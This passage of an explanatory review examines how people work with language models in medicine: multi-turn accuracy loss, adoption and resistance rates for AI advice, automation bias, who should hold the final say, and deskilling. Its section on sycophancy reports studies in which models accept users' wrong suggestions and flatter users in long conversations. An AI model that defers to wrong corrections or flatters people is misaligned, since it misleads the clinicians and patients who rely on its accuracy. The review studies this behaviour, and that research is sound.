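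The highest tier partly breaks this pattern. People substantially reworked the output in 60 per cent of consequential conversations but only 52 per cent of high-stakes ones, while the share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 per cent. Shao and colleagues interpret this first as closer scrutiny and later as a possible weakening of oversight. Both are plausible, since someone with an unfamiliar contract may ask for an explanation out of caution or because they don't know enough to change it. The study can't distinguish the two because it did not record whether the output was right.

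A problem got in the way of the person's goal in 49.7 per cent of conversations. The most common cause, in 42 per cent of these, was a vague request that the model misinterpreted. The model alone was at fault in 39 per cent and the person alone in 19 per cent. People tried to fix the problem in 78.7 per cent of the conversations that had one, usually by supplying missing material or correcting the model.

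Many of these attempts failed. Direct repairs led to a productive outcome 62 per cent of the time. Challenging the model's reasoning did so most often, at 82 per cent, while rewording the same request was more likely than other approaches to produce no progress. People who can challenge an argument probably know more about the subject, so these figures don't prove that challenging works better.

All these figures are best treated as approximate. The researchers tested each question on ten conversations from a public collection, where the model's labels at first matched human labels only 56 per cent of the time. They then rewrote the questions until the labels matched perfectly on the sampled conversations, which is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Because they received only grouped results, they couldn't check the labels against the Claude conversations themselves. The users of one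 company's chatbot may also differ from other people.

### What gets lost between person and model

A person who steers a model has to know what to tell it and recognise a good answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well members of the public do this. They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a persistent headache. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups consulted a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

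When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent. These participants were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. In the terms of the previous section, augmentation was negative on the first task and close to zero on the second. Synergy was negative on both, by at least 60 percentage points on the first and at least 12 on the second.

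During the conversations, the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the full scenario, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the opening message gave only partial information, and only 7 of those 16 users added symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

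The second loss was larger. About half of the people whose conversation contained a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39 per cent were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat because it rewards long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants were also imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher test scores will lead to better results with real users. A hospital doctor would probably lose less at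 the second stage than a patient. Anyone can make mistakes at the first stage, as did the people in *ChatBench* who left out part of a question they had in front of them.

In a repeat of the experiment, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Almost all the evidence on long conversations comes from simulated users, so it may not hold for real people.

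### When requirements arrive piecemeal

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split the instructions for tasks such as school maths problems and short programs into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the first message asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and later messages give the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value. Across 15 models and six types of task, scores were on average 39 per cent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The new wording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message still achieved 95 per cent of their original score.

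The researchers ran each task ten times and measured two things:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by only about 16 per cent, but unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied widely from one run to the next. They tended to answer before they had all the details, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. On the maths problems, deleting the model's earlier replies restored some of the lost accuracy.

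Those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team has since tested newer models and found a loss of 33 per cent, down from 39. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming.

People also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated a user who could reveal a new detail, revise an old one or switch to a related task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right when each kind of change happened twice.

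| Task | One complete message | Details revealed | Details revised | Task switched | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99 | 96 | 97 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Web research | 65 | 46 | 61 | 62 | 57 |
| Software repair | 86 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 handled new details well in maths, where older models had failed badly, but not in web research. Switching tasks caused more trouble in maths and database queries. Small differences in the table mean little, since the software test had only 50 tasks and the database and research tests had only 100 each. The model even did better on web research with all three kinds of change than with new details alone.

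*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger decline. Its eight models averaged 91.7 per cent with a complete request and 55.4 per cent when the same request arrived in pieces. Several of the models were small, but the group included versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The GPT-5.6 version fell only from 96 to 93 per cent on code, but from 94 to 43 per cent on database queries. Five of the eight models, which differ greatly in size, scored between 42 and 43 per cent on those queries, so something in the test, rather than the models' ability, may be limiting the score.

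Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a person considers a change and decides against it. For example, a customer buying four bags wonders about buying two, then sticks with four. This lowered accuracy by a further 8 points, although the task had not changed. The rejected idea appeared in about 60 per cent of the new errors.

A model can also remember a requirement but fail to apply it fully. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Grok 4.5 remembered that a user had a cat and avoided lilies, which are toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them. The decline appears in models that use tools as well. In *ToolTurns* (2026), they scored 2 to 16 points lower on a second follow-up request than on the opening one. However, the grader did not see the evidence the models had gathered earlier, which may explain some of the gap.

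The direction of the effect is hard to doubt because so many tests agree on it, but the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates the problem, because real people misunderstand things, get frustrated and give up. However, their simulated user kept supplying details without criticising the model's drafts. The Claude conversations show that real people often do criticise drafts, and a good correction could fix an answer that these tests count as a failure.

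### When the model agrees too readily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt or flatter the user's view even when this makes its answers less accurate. When a person steers, it is hard to tell apart from good service because the model is supposed to do what the person wants. The model should shorten a letter if the doctor asks, but it should object if the doctor types "he isn't on a blood thinner" and the drug chart lists one. Training on preference ratings can teach the model to go along in both cases if raters like answers that agree with them.

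One way to test for sycophancy is to compare how often a model changes its answer after a correct suggestion and after a wrong one. A model that weighs the evidence should change far more often after the correct one. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models clinical questions and presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. Some models that first declined to answer later accepted a suggestion up to half the time, at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

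Spreading out the options also reduced accuracy and made the models less likely to reject wrong suggestions. The reductions averaged up to 30 per cent and reached 65 per cent in some models. This resembles sycophancy, but a model may instead be treating a newly offered answer as a hint about the right one, without deferring to anyone's opinion.

Flattery is easier to detect. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models continue real conversations and checked their replies for undesirable habits. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in longer conversations, largely because they flattered users and used deliberately human-sounding speech far more often there. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from fourth to fifth. A flattering tone doesn't show that a model changed its answer to please someone, though the two may well occur together.

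Sycophancy also makes the recovery figures from the Claude conversations harder to interpret. When people corrected what they saw as a factual error, the classifier rated the outcome productive 77 per cent of the time. But it could also have given that rating when the person was wrong and the model agreed anyway.

### Which safeguards help

A clarifying question before the first draft can give the model a fact it would otherwise have to guess. In the medical experiment, some people who had left out symptoms supplied them when the model asked. But in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, two extra messages that clarified a requirement without changing it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The simulated user asked those questions, so the experiment didn't directly test questions from the model. It still suggests that a model should ask only when the answer could change the result. When Laban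 and colleagues simply warned a model that the request might be incomplete, the gain was only about 1 per cent.

The evidence for restating the requirements is stronger. In the same experiments, repeating all the earlier requirements in every message improved results by 15 to 20 per cent, though scores stayed below those for a single complete message. Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a full and correct list of the current requirements at each turn. Its accuracy on database queries after a change of task rose from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a complete request. A busy doctor wouldn't have such a perfect list. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) uses a mediator to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which recovered much of the lost performance.

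The simplest approach is to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message, which also removes the model's earlier mistakes from the context. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to summarize the requirements. The person should then check that the summary doesn't include ideas they have rejected.

Developers may be able to make some of this unnecessary. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would if it came in a single message. The models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. Neither this training nor a summary would have solved the main problem in the medical experiment, because neither can supply a symptom the person never mentioned or help the person choose among the model's suggestions.

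Vats and colleagues propose rubrics and varied feedback, but the case for them rests more on argument than on measured effects. A rubric gives every rater the same criteria, so it should make ratings more consistent, but it doesn't widen what they cover. If the criteria for discharge letters don't mention whether the patient can follow the instructions, all the raters may overlook this. Raters with different backgrounds might notice the gap, but that won't help if the client who sets the criteria ignores them.

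The doctor can use the same safeguards in conversation by pasting a checklist into the first message and asking a colleague to read the draft. The checklist should stop the doctor from forgetting the new diuretic dose. It probably won't include the fact that the patient can't open his pill bottles, but a nurse who has watched him try might point that out.

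## The model advises and the person decides

A doctor who writes a discharge letter before asking a model to comment on it already has an answer when the advice arrives. Suppose the letter recommends repeating the patient's blood tests in a month, and the model suggests a week. The doctor has to choose, usually without being able to find out that day which answer is right. The quality of the letter then depends on how often the doctor and the model are each right, and on which answer the doctor chooses when they disagree.

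### The arithmetic of reliance

Two rates describe what people do with advice when either they or the model, but not both, started with the right answer:

- adoption rate (a) = among cases where only the model was right, the share in which the person switches to its answer
- resistance rate (r) = among cases where only the person was right, the share in which the person holds firm

Under-reliance lowers the adoption rate, and over-reliance lowers the resistance rate. Ideally both would be 100 per cent, but raising one tends to lower the other. Someone who switched in 70 per cent of disagreements without reading the advice would have an adoption rate of 70 per cent and a resistance rate of 30 per cent. For anyone who ignores the content of the advice, the two rates add up to 100 per cent. A higher total means the person can tell good advice from bad at least some of the time.

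Final accuracy also depends on how the two sets of answers overlap. Let B be the share of cases where both start out right, M the share where only the model is right, and P the share where only the person is right. Then:

- person alone = B + P
- model alone = B + M
- person with advice = B + aM + rP

The last line assumes that people keep their answer when the model agrees with it, and that they never find the right answer when both they and the model were wrong. Under these assumptions, a person with advice beats the model alone only if rP is greater than (1 − a)M, meaning that the person corrects more errors in the model's answers than they introduce.

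Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates. They asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, which gave 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

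Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse with help. The published counts are detailed enough to work out the full breakdown:

| Right at first | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The adoption rate was 110 out of 171, or 64.3 per cent, and the resistance rate was 31 out of 48, or 64.6 per cent. The two percentages add up to 129, which means the physicians were doing better than following advice blindly. But CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or about 87.5 per cent. This figure, calculated from the counts, agrees with the paper's statement that the assisted physicians did not exceed CORA's own accuracy. Augmentation was about +12 points and synergy about −5, the same pattern as in the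 pooled experiments.

The two rates are almost equal, but under-reliance led to many more wrong answers. The physicians failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA, and they gave up 17 right answers of their own for its wrong ones. (In six further decisions, a physician who agreed with CORA's right answer moved to a wrong one.) Even if the physicians had never given in to wrong advice, they would have reached only 84.9 per cent accuracy. To match CORA while still giving in to wrong advice as often, they would have had to adopt its answer in 146 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, or about 85 per cent.

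Over-reliance still matters. When a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis on the system's advice, the patient suffers an error that the hospital would not have made without the system. Better models make such cases rarer but not necessarily easier to spot. Chanda and colleagues warn that a system can raise average accuracy while its remaining errors become harder to catch, and want researchers to report results separately for cases where the person and the system disagree.

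All the physicians in the study answered alone first and with help second, so part of the gain may come from thinking again. The study also had no group with an ordinary search tool. It included only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, which probably makes the system look better than it is.

### When a citation seems to support the advice

The physicians' ratings of the cited passages turned out to be closely related to whether they took the advice:

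| | Only CORA right: physician switched | Only the physician right: physician held firm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer from CORA when no citation seemed to support it. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases (65 per cent). When CORA was right and a citation seemed to support it, they switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time. They were following the citations, which were little help in judging whether CORA was right.

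Using citations as a guide was still sensible. When a majority of the physicians rating a question thought a citation supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent on the other questions. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and a busy reader who recognises the topic may mistake the passage for proof.

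The lower row of the table shows a less obvious problem. When no citation seemed to support CORA, the physicians were rarely misled, but they also rejected its right answer in 33 of 50 cases. CORA was right twice as often as the physician in these disagreements, so following it every time would have produced 50 right answers out of 75. The physicians' own choices produced 40. They had reason to trust CORA less when the citation was poor, but they relied on their own judgment more than their record justified.

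The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions, so their exact size is uncertain, although the 95 per cent intervals (17 to 53 per cent with apparent support, 79 to 100 without) do not overlap. The direction of cause is a bigger worry. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone the answer had already persuaded may have read the passage more generously. The researchers propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

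Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine that suggests citations do affect people directly. People without expert knowledge reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers came with citations, even if the researchers had picked those citations at random. Trust reported on a questionnaire is weaker evidence than a changed decision, but the content of random citations can't explain the added trust. Citations can also lead people not to check the sources, as happened with lawyers whose court filings cited cases that a model had invented.

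### Wrong advice followed and right advice ignored

In ordinary use, wrong advice is too rare for researchers to learn much about it from a small study, so some insert errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

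The physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered partly flawed advice scored 73.3. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that looking at the advice was optional and that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to.

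Training therefore didn't make these physicians immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points include both the harm from flawed advice and the loss of good advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

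Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The system was fake and was wrong unusually often, so a hospital can infer little about its own software from the size of the fall.

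People also find it hard to notice when advice has harmed them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that medical students gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. Students who can't tell the two apart have no good way to correct how much they rely on the model.

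*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The trial randomly assigned 52 officers to an assistant based on GPT-4o and 51 to the usual records system. The assistant read the officers' notes as they typed, without being asked, and showed a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern.

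The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. But experts judged the diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often in the assisted officers' notes.

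A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice as safe or mostly safe in 918. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At least 439 of these were under-reliance, in which the officer disregarded some or all of a sound warning without good reason. The exact number can't be determined from these counts, so this lower limit subtracts all 82 cases with doubtful advice and all 195 cases of full compliance from the 716.

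This probably explains part of the disappointing result. It can't explain all of it, since many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. The clinics also already had regular audits and feedback, so they had less room to improve than poorer clinics would.

Under-reliance also occurs outside overworked clinics. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard with 227 radiologists. The AI read chest X-rays better than 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but its help didn't improve their average performance because they gave its output too little weight. They did benefit when they were uncertain and the AI's prediction was confident, but they did worse when its prediction was uncertain.

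*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that supports referrals to specialists, found no sign of copying either. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is some evidence against blind deference, but the result would have been the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

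Whether people rely too much or too little on the model's advice seems to depend heavily on the setting. A study participant given six written cases and a fluent recommendation may rely on it too much because they have little other information. A clinical officer with a full waiting room may give the advice too little attention because other patients are waiting. It would be unwise to design a system on the assumption that one error always dominates.

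### Which safeguards help

Explanations are the most popular safeguard because they are meant to let the person check the adviser's reasons, but they don't reliably do so. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and showing a visual explanation did not remove the harm. It also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

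Showing how the model gathered its evidence has a similar weakness. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three physicians 315 cases with images. In 84 per cent of cases, the physicians preferred the reasoning of a model that displayed its searches and calculations, but they still put too much trust in some of its wrong answers. The study is better evidence of what physicians find convincing than of how they would act, because it had only three physicians and they ranked outputs rather than treating patients.

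Better evidence supports displaying the model's confidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The group shown this extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

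The rating came from three models of different families, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT's own confidence alone, which may be as uninformative as GPT-5-mini's was in the earlier experiment. Other models can catch an error that the first one missed. However, researchers inserted the errors in this trial, and a second model may detect these more easily than a natural mistake that it would have made itself. If several models miss the same error, the light will be green even though the doctor needs a warning. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the case-by-case rating, so we can't tell which of them helped.

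The person can also commit to an answer before seeing the model's. People who have already thought about the case should be harder to mislead. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of opinions matters. They were responding to the diagnostic trial described earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). One suspected reason for the small gain in that trial was that physicians didn't know how to use GPT-4.

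Everett and colleagues therefore built a custom version of GPT-4 and had 70 American physicians paste the full written case into it. In one group, the model gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians first answered using their usual resources, then gave the model the case and their answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, list where the two opinions agreed and differed, and criticise both.

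There was no sign that physicians did better by answering before they saw the model's opinion. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the model's opinion, while those who saw it first scored 85 per cent. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

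This result doesn't settle whether answering first is worse. The model's advice was unaltered, and the paper gives the model's score on its own as 87 per cent in one place and 90 per cent in another. When advice is that good, anything that makes people stick to their own opinion is likely to lower the average score. Answering first is meant to raise the resistance rate, but the trial contained too little wrong advice to measure that. A fair test would compare the two orders with deliberate errors added to the advice.

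When the physician answers first, that answer can also influence the model's. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. This influence makes the second opinion less useful, and the physician may take the agreement as confirmation. The obvious remedy is for the physician to write down an answer but not show it to the model until the model has given its own.

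Forced reflection goes further by requiring the person to check the advice before accepting it. The dermatology study suggests indirectly that this may not work well. Its physicians could not revise an answer until they had read every cited passage and judged whether it contained enough information to support the advice. This is more checking than most busy clinicians would do, yet they still gave up correct answers in most of the cases where a passage appeared to support a wrong one. The study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so the checking may still have prevented some errors. Chanda and colleagues list a compulsory check before revision among the designs researchers should test.

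Readers checking a passage could perhaps ask "What would I expect to find in this passage if my answer were right?" instead of "Does this passage support the answer?", which encourages them to find a connection. The new question might make it easier to notice that the passage fits both answers. This is only a conjecture, but it would be easy to try.

Any of these safeguards may also work differently in the hundredth case than in the sixth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They split the total effect of advice into two parts:

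- immediate effect = the result when a person gets advice for the first time, minus the result without any advice
- habituation effect = the result when a person has had advice all along, minus the result when they get it for the first time

A traffic light might have a good immediate effect but a bad habituation effect if people learn that it is nearly always green and stop looking. The habituation effect could also be good, if people learn which warnings deserve attention. To separate the two effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend that researchers start and stop the advice at different times for different people.

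Their example from outside medicine is a field experiment in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial and received an algorithm's advice in randomly chosen cases. Imai and colleagues, who analysed it in 2023, looked for signs that advice in one case had affected the judge's later decisions. They found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

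### Should the person keep the final say?

Having the model advise is a comfortable arrangement because the person stays in charge. It is easy to justify when the person makes better decisions than the model, but harder when the model does better alone and the person's final say makes decisions worse on average.

The widest gap so far comes from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. Unlike systems that receive the whole case at once, MAI-DxO gathers information in steps, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A simulated panel of clinicians decides what to ask about the patient's history and which examinations and tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. A program called the orchestrator coordinates the work.

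On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with reference materials and, according to a Korean news report by Park (2026), 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

The study compared physicians and MAI-DxO working separately, but the formulas above let us roughly estimate the results if MAI-DxO only advised. If the physicians who scored 36 per cent adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice at the rates in the dermatology study, they would score between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on how far their errors overlapped with the system's. That is much better than they did alone, but at least 12 points worse than letting the system decide. A patient who only wanted the right diagnosis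 would have reason to object to the physician's veto.

Treatment planning shows a similar gap. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians in China wrote plans for difficult cases. Their plans averaged 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with a search tool and 66 with an AI system that used the same body of knowledge. On the same cases, the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it had assisted.

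That comparison favours the system somewhat. The score counts how many of the experts' requirements a plan states, and the developers built the system to spell out alternatives and conditions. A physician who leaves out something obvious loses points, even though the patient might receive the same treatment. The system's plans were shorter, however, so length doesn't explain the advantage.

One argument for keeping the physician in charge is that the tests leave out information a physician would normally have. The MAI-DxO cases are given to both the physician and the model as text, so the physician can't see how ill the patient looks. This makes P too small in the formulas. But as with the pill bottles, the argument supports giving the physician the final say only where the physician knows something that the record lacks.

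The comparison was also narrow. Sizov (2026) points out in a Ukrainian report that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle such difficult cases, and the study did not include them. A generalist working alone is the wrong benchmark for a teaching hospital, although it may be the right one for a patient who would wait months for a specialist. Medical journals also deliberately choose unusual cases. The system still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which partly answers this objection.

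Simulated cases also end with a diagnosis, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. The Nairobi trial is a reason to take this limit seriously, since better notes there did not clearly reduce treatment failures. But the model in that trial only gave advice, which the officers often ignored, so the trial can't show how patients would have fared if the model had made the decisions.

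Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. In the dermatology study, physicians had the final say, and they corrected 31 of CORA's errors but changed 67 of its right answers to wrong ones. A hospital could still prefer this arrangement if the errors that the physicians caught were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as the ones they introduced. A missed melanoma, for example, is worse than several unnecessary prescriptions for cream. This is a legitimate argument for giving physicians the final say, but it depends on whether they are better at catching dangerous errors than harmless ones. The published counts don't show whether they are, though a hospital can check.

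At present, a person also has to answer for the decision. That may be a good reason to require a doctor's signature, but the signature doesn't make the decision more accurate. Hospitals should be honest about whether they are giving doctors the final say for accountability or for accuracy.

On present evidence, it makes sense for the doctor to keep the final say in real care, mainly because the strongest results for models come from simulations. There is much less reason to assume that the doctor's judgement is better than the model's whenever they disagree. For the discharge letter, a reasonable rule would be for the doctor to overrule the model only when they can name a fact missing from the record or an error they have confirmed, and not because of a general feeling that a month is soon enough for the blood tests.

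Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Park. The cases where the doctor and the system disagree will be more informative than the system's average accuracy. If the researchers record the doctor's first opinion, the system's opinion, the final decision and what happened to the patient, they can calculate both reliance rates and see which overrulings helped the patient.

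## What reliance does to a person's own skill

The formulas for advice treat the doctor's own ability as fixed, but working with a model can change it. A doctor who no longer works out follow-up plans may stop noticing when the model's plan is wrong. This would lower the doctor's accuracy when working alone, and probably the resistance rate too.

The risk affects every mode, because each one depends on skills that people practise less when a model helps them. Someone who steers a model or writes with it has to recognise a bad draft. A doctor who takes over a difficult case has to manage it alone, perhaps after months in which the model handled the easy ones. Someone who supervises an agent has to find faults in work they didn't do themselves. These skills matter most when the model fails, but a good model fails too rarely to give people regular practice.

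A loss of skill may not show up in ordinary performance figures. Augmentation, the team's improvement over the person working alone, rises when the person gets worse alone, even if the team's results stay the same. Researchers therefore have to test people without the model to detect a change in skill.

Deskilling is only one possible cause of a low score on such a test. There are two others:

- failed skill formation = the person never acquired the ability, because the model did the work that would have taught it
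- reduced effort = the person still has the ability but pays less attention, perhaps because they are used to the model catching mistakes

Someone who has lost a skill needs practice, and someone who never learned it needs teaching, but someone who has stopped paying attention may recover as soon as they start again.

### Endoscopists without their usual AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI was a tool that marks suspicious spots on the video, not a pre-trained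 language model. The date of an examination determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

In the three months before the AI tool was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

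This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this missing data important and suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remained after the adjustment.

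If the AI did cause the fall, it may have reduced the doctors' effort rather than their skill, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such tools become less motivated and less focused without them. They also cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

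Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied how endoscopists perform after AI is taken away. In Norway, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar image-detection tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

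| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect on them may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit reduced effort better than lost skill.

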